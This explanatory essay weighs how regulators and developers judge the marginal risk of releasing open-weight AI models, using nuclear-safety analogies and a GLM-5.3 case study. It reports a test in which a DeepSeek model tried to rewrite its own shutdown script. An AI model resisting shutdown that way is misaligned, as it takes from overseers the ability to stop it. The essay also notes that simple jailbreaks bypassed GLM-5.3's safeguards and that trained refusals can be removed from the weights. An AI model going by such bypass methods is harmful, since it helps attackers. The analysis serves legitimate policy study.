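Because deaths from reactor accidents are so rare, engineers use earlier steps in an accident as proxies. They estimate how often a reactor's core would be seriously damaged, and how often this would lead to a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could leave. The usual benchmarks per reactor are once in 10,000 years for core damage and once in 100,000 years for a large release. Suppose such a release would give the average person within a mile a 3% chance of dying soon afterwards. At once in 100,000 years, that person's yearly risk is 0.00001 × 0.03 = 0.0000003, which is within the first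 goal. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggested deriving capability thresholds for AI from a risk threshold.

### Judging a change by its increase and the total

Nuclear plant operators often ask to change equipment or procedures in ways that make an accident slightly more likely. Since 1998, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used Regulatory Guide 1.174 to judge such requests. The NRC considers how much the change would increase the yearly frequency of core damage and, for all but the smallest increases, the plant's total core damage frequency.

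| Increase in yearly core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Very small. The NRC will consider it without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Small. The NRC will consider it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

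The same scheme applies to large early releases, with every number ten times lower. A requested change must also preserve backup layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the plant must monitor the results. The guide treats the boundaries as approximate because estimates of core damage are uncertain.

Suppose a plant wants to allow more time for repairs to its emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the electricity grid fails. Engineers estimate that the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year. There is a 0.002 chance that both generators are out of action at that moment, and a 0.1 chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. This sequence would damage the core 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.000006 times a year. Longer repairs would raise the chance that both generators are out of action to 0.003, and the frequency of core damage to 0.000009 times a year, an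 increase of 0.000003, or 3 in a million.

If the plant's total risk from all causes is 40 in a million, the change raises it to 43 in a million. That is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, so the request passes this part of the review. The same change would fail at an older plant with a total of 120 in a million, which is already above the limit. That plant's operator should be looking for ways to reduce its risk. A test of marginal risk alone would treat the two plants alike, because the increase is the same.

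The total also helps with repeated requests. Twelve changes that each add 0.9 in a million would each count as very small, but together they would add 10.8 in a million, more than the NRC would normally consider in one request. Under the guide, plants are therefore expected to track the cumulative effect of their changes, and reviewers look at past increases as well as the new one. A limit on open-weight releases could use the same joint test if someone could estimate the total.

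The NRC's total covers only one reactor, so four reactors on the same site could each have a core damage frequency of 90 in a million per year and pass, although their combined frequency would be about 360 in a million per year. At Fukushima, a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

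## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

When a nuclear operator wants to change its generators, the NRC compares the changed plant with the same plant as it stands. The developer of an open-weight model has no such obvious comparison. An analyst calculates marginal risk for stated actors over a stated period:

**marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not**

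Without the release, criminals might have no AI tools, closed models with safeguards, open-weight models that other developers have already published, or a very similar model that a rival publishes a month later. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which of these the analyst chooses as the baseline.

Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the period and the actors considered. A comparison on release day can't settle how much harm a release eventually causes, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further. A model may also add nothing to the capabilities of an intelligence service that has its own model but a great deal to an amateur's, so an average over the two would be inaccurate for both.

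Marginal risk can also be negative. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers decreases as well as increases. For example, a release could lower the risk of cyberattacks if defenders used the model to fix more weaknesses than attackers exploited.

### One model, three answers

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people would be 0.20% with no AI tools, 0.30% with closed models, and 0.40% with existing open-weight models as well. Releasing a hypothetical new open-weight model, M, would raise it to 0.42%.

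| Baseline | Yearly chance without M | Marginal risk of M (percentage points) | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 0.20% | 0.22 | 2,200 |
| Closed models only | 0.30% | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| Closed and existing open-weight models | 0.40% | 0.02 | 200 |

A developer who wants to publish M will probably quote the last row, and an opponent the first. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the first two rows measure more than the effect of M. The 0.22 points are the combined effect of all AI tools, including M, and the 0.12 points are the combined effect of all open-weight models.

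The developer can prevent at most 0.02 points of risk by withholding M. A government could have prevented the full 0.12 by restricting open weights from the start, but 0.10 of that now comes from released weights that nobody can recall. The larger figures are still useful because, like the NRC's total for a reactor, they show how much risk had built up before M arrived.

The developer could also compare publication with offering M only through its own servers. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines like this one, but warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, because users can get around their safeguards too. If a hosted version of M would raise the yearly chance to 0.405%, publishing the weights would add 0.015 percentage points compared with hosting. If criminals could easily trick the hosted version, so that it raised the chance to 0.415%, publication would add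 only 0.005 points, but only because the hosted version was more dangerous.

### Before AI or after it

Alaga and Chen's 2025 workshop paper *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (listed by the machine-learning conference ICML as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*) distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. M's marginal risk is 0.22 points against the pre-AI baseline and 0.02 against the post-AI baseline.

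Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. They worry most about a shift towards post-AI baselines, which can make every new model look safe while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable. In the invented example, M adds little to the existing risk, yet AI has more than doubled the chance of an attack. They recommend that developers name their baseline, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

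A fixed baseline also has problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says fixed standards provide consistency and clear benchmarks. But it argues that they could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that developers may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk by 0.05 percentage points in every row of the table. M would bring the total to 0.47%, and a comparison with the old figure of 0.20% would wrongly attribute the entire 0.27-point increase to AI.

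The analyst can avoid that error by estimating what the risk would be today if AI tools did not exist, rather than using the risk in some past year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to do this. The analyst breaks an attack into steps and uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice to estimate each step for attackers without language models, then estimates what the models add. This is feasible for common crimes such as ransomware. It is much harder for M, because no terrorist attack has come close to killing a million people, so the 0.20% would have to come largely from judgement. The risk that people lose control of an AI system would not exist without AI, so all of it is marginal.

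A post-AI baseline doesn't require imagining a world without AI, and it suits a developer who controls only one release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one, so if it is equally safe, the total risk stays about the same. M would join the older models instead of replacing them, and criminals could use whichever suited them best. M could therefore add risk even if it is no more dangerous than an older model.

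*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can help estimate marginal risk, but calls it "a slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a company's baseline should include its own models or only its competitors'. If M's developer had published models that account for 0.06 of the 0.10 points from existing open weights, leaving them out of the baseline would raise M's figure from 0.02 to 0.08. A developer should at least say whether its baseline includes its own models.

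### Absolute risk, residual risk and uplift

Absolute risk is the total risk, with no baseline subtracted. After M's release, it is 0.42% a year. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data on the total. A tester can give M and an older model the same tasks and see which helps more, without knowing how many people want to carry out an attack.

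Much of this advantage disappears when someone needs the answer in expected deaths. If tests suggested that M made an attack 5% more likely, it would add 0.02 percentage points to an existing risk of 0.40%, but only 0.002 to one of 0.04%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want developers to state increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. To do this for M, an analyst still has to estimate the existing risk.

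Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose M would have raised the yearly chance from 0.40% to 0.46%, but its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, which cut the increase from 0.06 points to 0.02. The developer can truthfully report removing two-thirds of the added risk, though the residual risk is still 0.02 points compared with existing open models, and 0.42% in total. For an open-weight model, the calculation should count only safeguards that survive publication, which rules out trained refusals.

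Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with specified alternatives. It can differ sharply from marginal risk. Suppose four groups a year attempt the attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, which gives the existing risk of 0.40%. M might raise each group's chance to 0.105%, an uplift so small that a trial would need millions of participants to detect it. Or M might leave their chances unchanged but lead more groups to try, so that the average rises to 4.2 attempts a year. The yearly risk is 0.42% in both cases, though M provides no uplift in the second. Conversely, a model might double novices' scores on laboratory questions but add almost no risk, because none of them can obtain the pathogen.

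### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers can also use a prediction of what others will release as their baseline. If a rival will soon publish something equally dangerous, withholding M only delays the harm. Suppose M would add 200 expected deaths a year relative to existing open models. If nobody else published anything similar, releasing M would add 2,000 expected deaths over ten years. If a rival were certain to publish an equivalent model after six months, M would add risk only until then, so its marginal risk would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points, or 100 expected deaths.

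The argument can therefore cut the marginal risk by 95%, which makes it worth checking how far the prediction holds.

Since 2023, the number of open-weight models and the number of organisations making them have grown faster than those for closed models, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), so a rival will probably publish another strong model. It is less certain that this model will have M's dangerous abilities, since the rival might filter its training data more carefully. Even a small chance that no equivalent appears can greatly increase the marginal risk of releasing M. Suppose the release adds 100 expected deaths if an equivalent follows after six months, and 2,000 if none ever does. If the chances of these outcomes are 90% and 10%, releasing M adds 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 290 expected deaths, nearly three times as many as if the rival release were certain.

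Recent estimates that open models lag closed ones by about three to seven months measure how long the first open model took to match a closed one. A developer whose model would be the first open one at its level needs to know how long another developer would take to release a comparable model, which could be longer. Some of the releases that made the measured lag so short may also have come from developers who justified them by predicting that others would publish similar models.

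Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a policy that gives selected defenders a model before the public, while sophisticated attackers look for a substitute. With the paper's illustrative figures, defenders take about five months on average to put protections in place, and attackers take just over a year to find a substitute. By the paper's formula, a six-month head start then gives defenders about a 60% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute or the public gets the model. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers only three months, the chance is 11% even with a one-year head start.

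**How similar will the rival's model be?** Models with similar scores on one test are not necessarily interchangeable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's strongest closed model in August 2025, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. But Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software weaknesses and not for breaking into a network unaided. If the rival's model provided only 80% of M's added danger and did nothing to make M more useful, M would still add 40 expected deaths a year after the rival's release, raising its ten-year total from 100 to 480.

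Williams and colleagues identify three more conditions for the case where a rival's dangerous model is already available. Criminals must know about it, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers find the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may choose a famous model over a more dangerous but less well-known one, so a well-known company's release of M could matter even if an obscure equivalent already existed. A developer can download and test a rival's model if its weights are already open, but not if the model is only expected.

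For some harms, a rival's release doesn't replace the risk from M. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both roughly doubles the risk. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model.

Releasing M may bring the rival's release forward, but the argument treats the rival's plans as fixed. The rival could respond by building on M's weights, or by hurrying to avoid losing users. Suppose the rival is also working on a more dangerous model that would add another 0.05 points a year, and the release of M makes it publish that model three months earlier. This adds 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 points, or 125 expected deaths, which is more than the 100 from M itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it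 expects the others to. Two companies could both publish for this reason, making both predictions come true, even though neither would have published if it had expected the other to hold back.

### Whom withholding delays

The answers to these questions differ from one group of users to another. In Commey's model, each group obtains a substitute at a random time, and what a release adds for that group after t years is:

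**added capability = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)**

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so e^(−λt) is the chance that it still has none after time t. With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, its release adds more to the defenders' abilities. But at rates that leave 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders without a substitute, release adds nearly four times as much to the attackers' abilities.

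Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not steal one or train their own. They have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. This is a serious objection to the claim that "the bad guys already have it". A hostile state may well have an equivalent model, in which case withholding M does not weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But M could still help thousands of petty criminals who had nothing like it. The objection is weaker if the rival's model will also be open, because opportunists can then download that one.

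Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18% of them, but this share ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities. Commey's model is less useful for deciding whether to publish the weights than for showing what a developer would have to measure, including how quickly each group finds substitutes and how quickly defenders act.

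### Responsibility when several developers release

A developer whose prediction is correct may still face a moral objection. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the concept has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risk-taking. It reasons that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In reply, a commenter considers three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one developer stops, it falls only to 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is thus 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, although each project is enormously dangerous.

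The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example also supports the author's objection. Each of the three developers could say that stopping would barely help, and together they would make disaster almost certain. Williams and colleagues compare this with a person who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, so each has a marginal risk of zero, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

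Marginal risk is a good measure of what one developer's decision changes, but a poor guide to who is responsible for the result. It can also mislead a regulator that uses the developer's baseline. If a rule would stop both M and the rival's equivalent, the regulator should not subtract the harm expected from the rival's release, because the rule would prevent that harm too. Over ten years, the rule would prevent 2,000 expected deaths, compared with the 100 that M's developer could prevent by acting alone. If the rival is in a country that the rule doesn't cover, the rule would prevent only 100.

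## How developers and governments now judge open-weight releases

Developers write most of the rules for releasing model weights, and each applies its own rule to its own models. Most of these rules use a post-AI baseline, made up of existing open models, the best closed models, or both. Governments have mainly required developers to have a rule and explain it, while letting them choose how much risk the rule allows.

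### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on releasing models. The policy requires one approval before DeepSeek offers a model through its own servers and another before it publishes the weights. DeepSeek tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer the model or shut it down. If it plans to publish the weights, it also tests the model without the filters that run on its servers, because these filters aren't included in the download.

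The hosted version's filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a November test by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted version would have underestimated the unfiltered rate by a factor of about three.

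DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models, and gives it a level in each area.

| Level | Capability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
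| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

Red lines mark outcomes that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. It takes them from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the levels do not depend on a model's overall ranking. Suppose a new model scores 72 on manipulation, where the best closed model scores 70, but trails closed models badly in the other three areas. It would look like an L2 model on average, but DeepSeek would still have to treat it as L3 for manipulation and could not publish the weights without a safety margin in that area. This is sensible because a criminal needs only the ability relevant to the crime.

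The policy combines a relative test, which sets a model's level based on what other developers have released, with an absolute one, the red-line analysis, which assesses how far the remaining risk is from an unacceptable outcome. A model at L1 needs only the relative test. If the strongest open model had already crossed a red line in biology, a slightly weaker new model would be L1 and would not need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could still stop the release, since the policy rules out publishing any model whose remaining risk DeepSeek finds unacceptable. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news portal, it could also switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

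Testers have to assess what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Testing inclination is useful for a hosted model, but a criminal who downloads the weights can change the model's inclinations by fine-tuning it. A low inclination score is therefore better evidence about accidents, where the user leaves the model as it is, than about deliberate misuse.

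DeepSeek must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. According to 程 (2026), in the detailed press account *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company must record these estimates, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. Alaga and Chen had worried that post-AI baselines would hide the total risk that many models create together. A record of cumulative contributions could help with that, but the levels themselves do not depend on it.

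DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from the teams that release them, which should reduce the pressure on testers. But every voting member may work for DeepSeek, which wants to publish its models, whereas a nuclear operator that wants to change its generators must persuade an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

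The policy doesn't give the size of the safety margin for an L3 model, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders would struggle to check the margin even if the company had applied it carefully. The toxicologists' factor of 100 is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a company has divided by it.

It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha, found on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The report relied on copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the disappearance. A day later, ChinaTechNews described the policy without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may have taken the summary down to correct it, and an internal policy can remain in force without a public summary. But until the company restores the document or explains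 its absence, outsiders cannot hold it to these levels.

### The argument for lower capability thresholds

Concordia AI also wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, this time with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework is voluntary advice to developers, and it judges a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** covers where and how people will run the model, including which laws and forms of oversight apply.
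- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm, from criminals to operator error.
- **Enabling capability** covers what the model makes possible once someone has removed its safeguards.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example by fixing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger society can absorb. A release crosses the risk threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. DeepSeek's red-line analysis uses only the first three factors.

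Because the framework includes resilience, a model too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable once defences improve, which is reasonable. But published weights reach every country at once, and a hospital in a poor country may be far slower to repair its software than a bank in London. The framework does not resolve whose resilience a developer should consider, and that choice could change the developer's answer for the same model.

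The framework's main argument is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to carry out an attack, and anyone who gets its full help has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. Publishing the weights would lead to an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the developer hosts the model instead and its safeguards stop 95% of these people, the figure falls to 0.005. For an open release to be equally safe, the model would have to be weak enough that its full help gave only a 1-in-200,000 chance of success.

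How much lower the threshold should be therefore depends on how well closed safeguards work. In this example the thresholds differ by a factor of 20, but the factor would be two if the safeguards stopped only half of the attackers. The framework acknowledges that users get around closed safeguards too, but it does not give a factor or a way to calculate one.

The 1,000 people would differ in their ability to use the weights. The framework sorts users into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on tools made by others; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors, whose computing power is comparable to a developer's. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so at first the danger comes mainly from the better-equipped groups. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary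 users to download, so a developer should not assume that amateurs are harmless because they can't fine-tune a model themselves.

The framework also allows thresholds to rise over time if outside researchers find and fix problems in open models faster than people exploit them. This is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can use the same model to find and repair, but less so for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a patch.

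Developers then place the model in one of three zones, which resemble Britain's three bands of industrial risk. In the green zone, the developer can release the model in full, as long as the risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers access, for example by letting selected researchers use the model first. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The yellow zone is awkward for open weights because most of its restrictions end once the weights are public. A developer can use the extra time to learn more about the risk or help defenders prepare, but it then has to decide whether the model is now safe enough for the green zone.

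The framework excludes loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse than closed release. But in Concordia AI's own test, DeepSeek's model interfered with its shutdown script much more often without the hosted filters, which is at least some evidence that open release can increase the risk. One test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it supports DeepSeek's decision to assess loss of control as well.

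### Three shorter tests

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company explains that neither was among the most capable models, so it mainly considered whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" to the risk existing open models posed.

The company tested the models internally on dangerous knowledge, harmful requests and harmful content in 17 languages, and the results were in line with those of other open models. Four outside organisations tested them before release, and the company fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous they could become. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk.

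Thinking Machines Lab said that finding a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still make a dangerous task easier for its users. For example, an existing open model might be able to explain how to sabotage a pump, but only if the user can describe the fault in technical language. A new model with the same knowledge might accept a photograph of the control panel. The company therefore also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. This goes beyond DeepSeek's levels, which depend on how capable a model is relative to others.

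When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model with both a capability threshold and existing open models. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger version to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. They also found that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights. Requiring both comparisons is safer than relying on either alone, because the capability threshold stays the same when a rival publishes a more dangerous model.

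Meta set a different test in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The company began with catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and worked out what an attacker would need to cause each of them. It assessed models at three levels:

- If a model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.
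- If a model gave significant help towards a scenario without being enough to carry it out, Meta would not release it.
- If a model gave no significant help, Meta could release it.

Meta counted an outcome only if people could not already achieve it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. The strictest level is hard to reach because a model must "uniquely" enable an attack. If two developers were about to publish equally dangerous models, perhaps neither would qualify once the other was available. The middle level partly fixes this problem, because a model can give significant help even if another model gives the same help. But whether the help counts as significant depends on what Meta includes among the existing tools.

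### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it that month.

Under the code, each provider writes its own criteria for whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It must define levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may add estimates of risk. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or users get around its safeguards. The last of these is nearly certain for open weights. The code therefore calls for safeguards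 that can resist attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to distribute the model. If the risk is not acceptable under the provider's criteria, the provider must not put the model on the market.

The code also lets a provider do less testing and skip outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests and must not create materially different ways of causing harm. The provider must also know the reference model in detail and have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

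This last condition matters when the existing model is dangerous. DeepSeek's L1 requires only that a more capable open model exist, while the European test also requires that there be no reason to think the existing model unsafe. If a careless developer published a model that can help amateurs make a pathogen, a slightly weaker model could qualify for L1, but a provider in Europe that knew of the danger could not use that developer's model as its reference.

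Elsewhere, the code exempts a model from its rules against theft of the weights if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing by stealing the model, but two models with similar overall ability can be useful for different crimes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Making a model available for others to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so the law covers open weights.

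California's definition excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is a marginal test with a nearly pre-AI baseline. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's model. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a cyberattack that a model carries out itself.

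Neither American nor Chinese national authorities have set a limit on how much a release may increase risk. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, assesses open models but has done so after their release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends clearer security obligations, lists of prohibited uses and duties to disclose risks for open models. These measures could help people use open models more safely, but developers still decide whether to publish them.

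| Rule | Baseline | Increase allowed | Who decides | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strongest open model and leading closed models | No gain over the strongest open model at L1; above that, it depends on the red-line analysis | Company committee from L2 upwards | Size of the safety margin |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Existing tools and closed models | As much as society can absorb | Developer | How much lower thresholds should be for open models |
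| Thinking Machines Lab | Existing open models | Less than "material" | Developer | What is material |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Existing open models, with a separate capability threshold | No substantial advance | Developer | What is substantial |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools | Less than significant help | Developer | What is significant |
| EU code | Provider's own criteria, or a reference model | Set by the provider | Provider, with oversight by the European Commission | The level of acceptable risk |
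| California | Sources other than general-purpose AI models | No limit | Developer | How likely a catastrophe must be |

Some of these rules contain numbers, but none sets a maximum added likelihood of harm. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations determines which models need closer attention, and California's threshold of 50 victims determines how large a disaster must be to count. HSE also used 50 deaths in its limit on industrial accidents, but it added a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. California's rule has no frequency, so it doesn't establish whether a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster is acceptable or a one-in-ten chance is too high.

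### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, and delayed publishing its weights. It first let selected security companies test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access through its own servers. According to the framework that Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI, it published the weights after completing its safety tests.

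ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The article lists three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and users can remove them.

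The weights were public by early September, less than three weeks after that article appeared on August 17. Z.ai may have given its security partners more time privately. But in Commey's illustrative example, defenders take about five months on average to put protections in place, so a few weeks would have helped only the quickest.

On September 29, Anthropic published a critical assessment of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

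In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Even an unskilled attacker could therefore get help from GLM-5.3. The tests are less informative about skilled attackers, who could have removed stronger safeguards from the weights. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

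In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attack tools in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GLM-5.3's level under DeepSeek's policy would depend on which closed models it is compared with. CAISI described it on September 17 as the most capable open model for cyberattacks, so it would be at least L2. It would be L3 if the comparison were with Mythos Preview, since the two performed about equally well. But Anthropic had newer models by August, and Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, which suggests L2. An L2 model needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval but no documented safety margin. A developer could therefore avoid having to document a safety margin by choosing a stronger closed model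 for comparison.

Releasing GLM-5.3 would be harder to defend under Thinking Machines Lab's test, which compares a model with existing open models, because CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above them. Under Meta's test, GLM-5.3 might not have uniquely enabled any attack, because Mythos Preview already existed. But criminals had no access to Mythos Preview, so counting it as an existing tool would make the marginal risk look much smaller than it was.

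In an October 6 reply to Anthropic, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He argued that this weakened the case for banning open models.

The lack of reported attacks is evidence, but it rules out only a large and visible increase. Suppose the release added an average of 50 serious attacks a year, spread evenly, and investigators publicly linked each one to the model immediately. The chance of hearing about none in five weeks would be under 1%. If they linked only one attack in ten that quickly, the chance would be about 62%. If the release added an average of one very serious attack a year, there would be a 91% chance of seeing none in five weeks, even with perfect reporting. Investigators also have less evidence than they would for a closed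 model, because Z.ai cannot see how people use downloaded copies. Attackers may need months to build a new model into their methods.

Both companies and their allies have commercial interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the position of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence. CAISI's assessment supports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable, but that capability alone does not show that publishing the model was a mistake.

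Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. This benefit would remain even if GLM-5.3 increased the number of cyberattacks. A developer could accept Anthropic's estimate of the danger and still publish for this reason, but it would have to decide how many additional attacks it would accept in exchange for distributing power more widely.

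## Measuring how much a release adds

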